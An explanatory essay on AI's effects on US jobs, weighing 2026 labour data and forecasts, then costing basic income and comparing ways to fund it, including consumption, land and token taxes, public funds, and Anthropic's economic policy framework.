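American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hiring has been erratic all year, with monthly changes ranging from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

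The unemployment rate nevertheless fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the past year, the labour force has shrunk by a million. The rate excludes people who give up looking for work in the kind of despair that Lin forecasts, but there can't be very many of them yet. Even if all of those million people had wanted a job and been counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. Many of them presumably retired, left the country, or stopped working for other reasons.

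Economists disagreed about what the November report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed out that wages had risen by 3 percent while prices had risen by 3.7 percent. She described the economy as "low hire, low fire", which fits the research on hiring and job searches fairly well, since people with jobs are keeping them and unemployed people are waiting longer to find one.

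According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but in most age and education groups, people who have been looking for work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. People with degrees are still less likely than others to have been looking that long, though the difference is shrinking.

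### Layoffs blamed on AI, and jobs building data centres

Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explained that the two figures aren't comparable, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimated difference from a trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

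Companies have blamed AI for an average of about 5,000 layoffs a month, or roughly one in forty job losses at the recent rate. A government survey found that 7.4 million Americans lost their jobs to layoffs, closures and similar causes from 2023 to 2025, or about 206,000 a month. Goldman's own estimate of AI's total effect, which includes jobs that firms never filled, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

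The effect seems to be growing. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) quoted Goldman's Sarah Dong as writing that it had become "increasingly visible in recent months". Goldman sees it in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, and an October memo added finance, telecoms and administrative services. Two weeks earlier, in his article on Lin, Wilkins had called the evidence scant.

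The reasons companies give for layoffs are a poor guide to the actual causes. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October. The number fell 97 percent although AI had not become less capable. A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and employers cite some reasons more often because they are fashionable.

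A chief executive whose company's sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, a practice known as AI washing. Other executives may avoid mentioning AI because they expect a public backlash. Starting in October 2025, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs over several months while investing heavily in AI, but said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy.

Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI without having AI do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs. A company that lays people off to pay for computing hasn't shown that software can do what they did. If the software can't, the company may have to hire again.

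Other events make it harder still to isolate the effect of AI. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and would probably have cut back even without AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributed the latest weakness in hiring to interest rates and inflation. Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would give AI to some employers at random across a whole economy and withhold it from others, so they have to compare occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

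### Why 4 percent unemployment doesn't settle the question

Lin thinks mass unemployment in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks he is completely wrong would also expect low unemployment in 2026, so low unemployment that year gives no reason to prefer either view.

We can learn little from the present level of job losses, as Goldman's estimate of 11,000 a month illustrates. That is 132,000 jobs a year, or 0.08 percent of American employment. The table shows how long AI would take to remove another 6 percent of jobs, which would raise unemployment to about 10 percent if nobody who lost work found another job.

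| Yearly job losses | Time until 6 percent of jobs are gone |
|---|---|
| Stay the same | 73 years |
| Double every year | 6 years |
| Grow tenfold every year | 3 years |

All three rows start from the same figure, so today's data fit a forecast of almost no effect this century about as well as a forecast of a crisis before 2030. The outcome depends on the growth rate, which will take several years of data to estimate well. The 15 to 19 percent change in the shortfall of young workers over a year suggests steady growth so far, far short of a doubling.

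Low unemployment does count against the view that employers would replace workers as soon as AI could do most of their tasks. If that were true, there should have been many more layoffs by now. Low unemployment also counts a little against forecasts of very fast change, since a very fast change would have been more likely than a slower one to have visible effects in 2026.

### What other forecasters expect

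The warning closest to Lin's came from his own chief executive. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. Unemployment is now slightly lower than when he spoke. Entry-level work is a better test. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 3 percent a year since late 2022, but it would have to fall by about 13 percent a year to halve in five years. Amodei said only that this could happen, and he may still be right if the decline speeds up a lot.

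Goldman's economists expect far fewer job losses than Lin does. They forecast that AI could displace about one in 11 workers, and they think most of the layoffs will come during a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They agree with Lin about 2027, when they expect "low-hire, low-fire" full employment to continue, with larger effects in later years, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026).

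The effect of those layoffs on unemployment depends on their timing as well as their number. One in 11 American workers is about 14.5 million people. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 1.45 million a year, fewer than the 2.5 million or so who already lose their jobs in a typical year, and most would probably find other work. If a recession brought half of the layoffs into a single year, they alone could push unemployment above 8 percent. Goldman's theory also implies that a calm labour market before a recession is weak evidence about what will happen during one.

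Forecasts of AI's abilities vary even more. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Lin expects AI to match the best human in almost every field around the end of 2027. His standard requires more skill but allows some exceptions, whereas a single occupation could delay the date in the institute's question.

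| Forecaster | What happens | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Almost everyone becomes permanently unemployable | No date, but no mass unemployment in 2027 | "Very likely" |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear and unemployment reaches 10 to 20 percent | By May 2030 | "Could" happen |
| Goldman Sachs | One in 11 workers lose their jobs to AI | Mostly after 2027, probably in a recession | "Could" happen |
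| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) | Median dates, if it happens this century |
| Barnett | Wages fall below subsistence | Within 20 years, or within 100 | 1 in 3, or 2 in 3 |

Lin's forecast is the most extreme in the table and the hardest to prove wrong, because it sets no deadline and could still be called "very likely" in 2060. Amodei's has a deadline, so it will be clear by the middle of 2030 whether it came true. Only Barnett's gives both a date and a probability for an outcome like Lin's.

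The record of past forecasts gives Lin some support. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached 100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent by September.

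The panels' dates are therefore probably too late. If progress takes two thirds of the time the superforecasters expect, their date of 2047 becomes 2040, and the actual date could easily be earlier. But Lin works at an AI company, and Todd's evidence suggests that people there tend to forecast dates slightly too early. Neither correction brings the two forecasts very close together.

More importantly for Lin's forecast, Todd scored predictions about AI and the companies that sell it, not predictions about jobs, which have so far overestimated the change. The spike in graduate unemployment that Fink predicted didn't happen in the summer of 2026, and the halving of entry-level jobs that Amodei predicted is far behind schedule, even though AI improved faster than nearly anyone expected. Someone who had known in early 2025 how good AI would be by now would probably have predicted much higher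 unemployment than 4 percent. This record is short, and the delay could end quickly if employers stop checking AI's work. Still, it is a reason to be less sure about when people will lose their jobs than about when AI will be able to do those jobs.

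## How governments could support people who can no longer earn

Lin expects people who can't find work to "strictly rely on government welfare", in the words of a post on X that Mark reproduced. The press accounts don't cover how much he thinks people would get or who would pay for it. Governments would have to find the money whether the jobs disappear in 2030 or 2060, and much of what they spend now comes from taxes on wages.

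### How much tax revenue depends on wages

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, individual income taxes brought in 52.7 percent of American federal revenue, according to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. Social insurance taxes, which employers and workers pay mostly on wages, brought in another 33.5 percent. The combined 86 percent overstates how much the government depends on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and profits from selling shares. The tax withheld before people receive their money is a closer measure, since most of it comes out of pay. From October 2025 to April 2026, it came to 2.23 trillion dollars of the 3.32 trillion in federal revenue, or 67 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate income tax brought in 6 percent.

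Official plans assume that wages will keep growing. In April the White House (2026) projected that social insurance receipts would rise from 1.85 trillion dollars in 2026 to 3.11 trillion in 2036. At present tax rates, that would require payrolls to grow by roughly two thirds.

If workers' share of national income falls, tax revenue falls relative to the economy, but not necessarily in dollars. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent, and workers earn 60 percent of national income. The government then collects 24 percent of national income, close to the American figure for all levels of government. If workers' share drops to 5 percent, the same tax rates bring in only about 16 percent. But if the economy has grown by a little over half, the government collects as many dollars as before. It could still fund what it funds now, but could not also support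 tens of millions of people who have lost their wages.

### What 2,000 dollars a month would cost

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work or have other money. The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them 2,000 dollars a month would cost about 6.5 trillion dollars a year. Federal revenue in fiscal 2026 was 5.40 trillion dollars and spending was 7.40 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Even if the government spent money on nothing else, its revenue would fall about 1.1 trillion dollars short of the cost of the payments.

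Lawder (2026) reported in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* that the 2026 deficit was an estimated 6.2 percent of GDP, which puts GDP at about 32 trillion dollars. The table compares a basic income with paying the same amount only to people who lose their work.

| Who receives 24,000 dollars a year | Number of people | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose work if unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent | 10 million | $0.24 trillion | 0.7% |
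| Three quarters of today's workers | 120 million | $2.9 trillion | 9% |
| Every adult | 270 million | $6.5 trillion | 20% |

The last row overstates the net cost while most people have jobs. If someone on a good salary receives 24,000 dollars and pays 24,000 dollars more in tax, the two amounts cancel out. The government could also offset some of the cost by ending some existing benefits. As jobs disappear, fewer people can pay the money back through tax, so the net cost gets closer to the full 20 percent of GDP at the time when people need the payments.

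Growth would make the payments much more affordable. In the tax example above, the government would need 24 percent of the original national income for its existing programmes and another 20 percent for the basic income. With wages at 5 percent of income and no change in tax rates, the economy would have to be about 2.8 times as large to pay for both. Growth on that scale is plausible if AI can do nearly all work. The calculation assumes that the government doesn't increase either kind of spending as the economy grows, which people might not accept in a country nearly three times as rich. The payments would probably be harder to fund earlier, when many people have lost their jobs but the economy has grown by only 10 or 20 percent.

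### Which taxes could pay for it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give a formula for the most that a tax on wages can raise. If s is labour's share of national income and ε measures how much less people work when the tax goes up, the maximum as a share of national income is

s/(1 + εs).

If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of national income when labour's share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent when labour's share is 10 percent. Once labour's share falls below about 22 percent, no tax on wages can raise a fifth of national income.

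Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption, as a sales tax does. Everyone pays it when they spend, including people who live on inherited shares, and it doesn't discourage investment. Suppose someone has 100 dollars and investments return 10 percent a year. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, she can buy 80 dollars' worth of goods now, or invest and buy 88 dollars' worth next year, so investing still gets her 10 percent more. With a 50 percent tax on investment income instead, she can buy 100 dollars' worth now or 105 next year, so investing gets her only 5 percent more.

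Americans consume about two thirds of national income, so a consumption tax of 30 percent could raise the 20 percent of GDP needed for the basic income. But if prices rise by 30 percent, 2,000 dollars would buy only as much as about 1,540 dollars does now. Growiec and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where a consumption tax reduces the value of the basic income it funds. To preserve what the 2,000 dollars can buy, the government would have to pay about 2,860 dollars a month and tax consumption at 43 percent, assuming people buy as much as before. This tax would be added to existing taxes, and it would give people a strong reason to buy things in unreported sales.

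Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so they also pay a larger share of it in consumption tax. The basic income more than makes up for this. Someone who spends $1 million a year before tax would pay $430,000 in tax and receive about $34,000 in basic income.

Taxing AI itself is more popular. According to Brookings, proposals in the United States include a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood think taxing tokens makes sense when, for example, a household pays for an AI tutor, but not when a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, because the tax would discourage useful investment. For the same reason, they would mostly avoid taxing robots and computing hardware at this stage. A robot tax could still encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but only while human work still has economic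 value.

AI companies are also much too small to pay for a basic income by themselves. In July, Todd put the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 100 billion dollars. A basic income of 2,000 dollars a month for every adult would use that up in less than six days. Their revenue will probably grow enormously, but much of the gain from AI is likely to go to the companies that use it and their customers, which is another reason to tax consumption in general.

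A tax on land rents has fewer drawbacks than most other taxes. Landowners can't respond to it by producing less land, so it doesn't reduce supply. Land is also one of the resources most likely to become expensive if AI makes nearly everything else cheap.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems control most capital and use its output mainly to build more capital. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy, so taxing it would miss most of the wealth. They compare taxing the capital itself to harvesting, where taking too much slows the stock's growth and taking too little leaves people without its benefits. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4 percent a year. With faster growth and a different assumption about how people value future consumption,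 the best rate is 11 percent. Either rate could support people very comfortably if the AI systems, or whoever controls them, continued to pay the tax.

### Public funds and Alaska's dividend

A government could own shares in companies and pay the returns to its citizens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of proposed AI taxes, mentions a plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for companies that make generative AI to pay a tax in shares. If a company with 100 million shares issued 5 million new ones to a public fund, it would spend no cash, and its existing shareholders would still own about 95 percent of the company.

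Korinek and Lockwood like such funds because they work as insurance. The shares are probably worth a great deal if AI replaces most workers. They may be worth little if AI stalls, but most people would then still have wages. However, a fund would need about 160 trillion dollars, or five times US GDP, to pay every American adult 2,000 dollars a month from a 4 percent return.

Alaska has run a smaller version since 1982, when the Alaska Permanent Fund began paying a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. Voters created the fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. It holds more than $80 billion, over $100,000 for each Alaskan, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Much of the fund's return now pays for the state government instead.

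The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped Alaskans from working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found no effect on total employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. But 1,000 dollars a year is too little to live on, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace a wage.

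### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework in June, five months before Lin's interview came out. The framework recommends measures for the American government at three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent, with a lot of movement between jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain their staff |
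| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, limits on how fast firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public spending on care and community work, and possibly basic income, public funds and new taxes |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a claims handler on 60,000 dollars becomes a care assistant on 40,000, the government might pay her half of the gap, or 10,000 dollars a year, for two years. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less unemployment benefit and pay more tax. It adds that the results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance would suit the middle of Lin's sequence, when people still find other jobs,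 but it pays nothing to someone who can't find one.

The investment accounts would build on federal accounts for newborns and could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to compensate people who lose their jobs soon. If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules that slow the replacement of workers, but only if they applied to every firm.

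The framework is least specific about the highest level of unemployment, the outcome Lin considers very likely. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate particular policies for that level and lists basic income only as a possibility. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has gone further, calling for government responses that include basic income. Alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged 350 million dollars for research and a fellowship programme (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). That sum would fund a national basic income of 2,000 dollars a month for about half an hour, though it is not meant for benefits.

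Using the unemployment rate as the main trigger is also risky because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 30 out of 100 workers lose their jobs and 25 of them give up looking, only 5 of the remaining 75 count as unemployed. The rate is then 6.7 percent, close to the framework's mildest level. Anthropic does say that governments should also watch wages and the size of the labour force.

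Mark mentioned the framework together with a projection of nearly 20 percent unemployment by 2030 among cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff). The projection comes from a separate working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (September 2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

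| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so workers in non-cognitive jobs become scarcer and earn 34 percent more than they would without AI. The model therefore covers only the start of what Lin expects, but total unemployment is still above the framework's middle level.

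The 17.9 percent figure depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If they adjust immediately, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, but those with jobs earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. A benefit tied to the unemployment rate would then pay them nothing extra.

Korinek and colleagues also estimated the cost of compensating people who lose income because of AI. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. In a less favorable case, AI replaces many people but makes production only a little cheaper, and compensation takes 84 percent of the gain in GDP. A country could afford that too, but the people who had to give up the gains would probably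 object.

### What trials of cash payments found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of regular cash payments. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month for comparison, and a lottery decided who got the larger amount. All the participants were between 21 and 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois.

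In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that people who got 1,000 dollars a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about 1,500 dollars lower, a drop of about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't find noticeably better jobs.

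*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), a companion paper by Sarah Miller and colleagues, found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year and that people had less trouble affording food. These benefits had faded by the second year, and the payments had no clear effect on physical health.

The trial is good evidence that 1,000 dollars a month doesn't make most people stop working, but that matters much less if there are no jobs to give up. Almost everyone in the trial could still look for work, and the payments added to their wages for a limited time. The trial was also too small to affect rents or taxes. If 270 million people got the money, landlords might raise rents, and someone would have to fund the payments.

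Studies of people who can't find work are more relevant. Anthropic cites research showing that extending unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and helped families keep up essential spending. But unemployed people are usually less satisfied with their lives than their loss of income alone would explain, so money doesn't remove all the harm.

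Some of that may come from being out of work when other people aren't. In *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days can't have changed much, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. If hardly anyone had a job, unemployment might carry much less shame. But people would still miss colleagues and a reason to get up, and a 20-year-old, unlike a retired person, would have no career to look back on.

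### When the income arises in another country

Lin's forecast covers all humans, but governments mostly support their own residents. The largest AI companies are in the United States and China. A Bangladeshi garment worker who loses her job to a robot can't claim American benefits, and her own government can't easily tax the company that made the robot. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's population is covered by any kind of social protection. Its framework is about the United States, and although Anthropic says the principles are meant to be global, it doesn't explain who would pay for support in poorer countries.

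Paying 100 dollars a month to each of the world's roughly 6 billion adults would cost 7.2 trillion dollars a year, or 22 percent of American GDP. Rich countries gave about 200 billion dollars in official aid in 2024. Aid would have to grow 36-fold to fund these payments, which are a twentieth of the American payment discussed above.

Poorer countries could tax purchases of AI services within their borders, wherever the company is based, although this would raise little if their people had nothing to spend. Those with useful minerals or cheap land for solar power could charge for them. AI could also make medicine and teaching so cheap that 100 dollars would buy much more than it does now. Robots will probably take longer to become cheaper than workers in these countries, so their governments may have more time to prepare.

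Companies could also voluntarily share their profits with people in any country. Under a windfall clause, which Korinek and Lockwood discuss, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. But the company would have to keep its promise when doing so had become extremely expensive, and competitors that promised nothing would have more money to invest.

Lin's last step is therefore weakest on support for the whole world. People in Dhaka might become unemployable as he predicts and have no welfare to rely on. Many would depend on relatives or grow their own food, as people without work in poor countries already do.

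### Would governments keep paying?

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less need for educated, healthy taxpayers, and many such governments neglect their people. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its rulers would have little reason to invest in their people. Workers could no longer put pressure on them by striking, and robots might replace the soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

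*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI tries to seize power. Companies that rely less on people grow faster, and they can use their money to influence laws, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

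People can keep political power without being needed for work, at least where they already have it. Employers no longer need most pensioners, yet pensioners have a lot of political influence in democracies because they vote. Norway is another example, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has saved much of the revenue for its citizens.

Pensions and Norway are less reassuring as examples for a country where almost no one can earn. Pensions have wide support partly because workers expect to draw one, and Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, they could threaten to leave whenever a government tried to raise their rates. A consumption tax wouldn't make the government depend on ordinary people again, because they would be paying it out of government benefits.

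Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may give a better idea of how supporting people who can't earn could turn out. Their governments rely largely on oil and gas revenue and treat citizens generously, though citizens have little say in government. Only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population get far less. So people can live well on state support without much political power, but they depend on the rulers' goodwill and on being counted as citizens.

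Drago and Laine recommend strengthening democratic institutions and spreading AI widely enough that ordinary people stay economically useful. If Lin is right about what AI will be able to do, spreading it can't keep people useful for long. The remaining option would be to strengthen institutions, and people have a better chance of getting the laws they want while employers still need their work.

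### Living on assets instead of benefits

People who own enough shares or property could live on the returns instead of welfare if they became unemployable. At a 4 percent return, an income of $24,000 a year requires $600,000 of assets. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the return on capital rises to 8.3 percent, and about $290,000 would be enough. But investors who expect this would bid up share prices in advance, so people who buy later would probably get lower returns.

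Some people already have 600,000 dollars, so Lin's word "strictly" is wrong for them, but most people don't. Someone who starts now, saves 10,000 dollars a year and earns 5 percent after inflation would reach that amount in about 28 years, in 2054. Many workers can't save nearly that much each year, and they would have to stop saving when they lost their wages.

Governments could give everyone assets, an idea known as universal basic capital. Each citizen might receive shares in AI companies and live on the dividends. Taking shares away from millions of owners is much harder than cutting a benefit, which a legislature can do in an ordinary budget. But unless the state banned people from selling their shares, some would sell them and spend the money or lose it to fraud, and the state would then have to support them anyway.

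Alaska shows that it matters who legally owns the money. The state constitution protects the fund's savings, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half the amount set by the usual formula, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that this was legal. The legislature decides each year how much Alaskans get, and they own no shares in the fund that they could sell or leave to their children, though they often think of the money as theirs.
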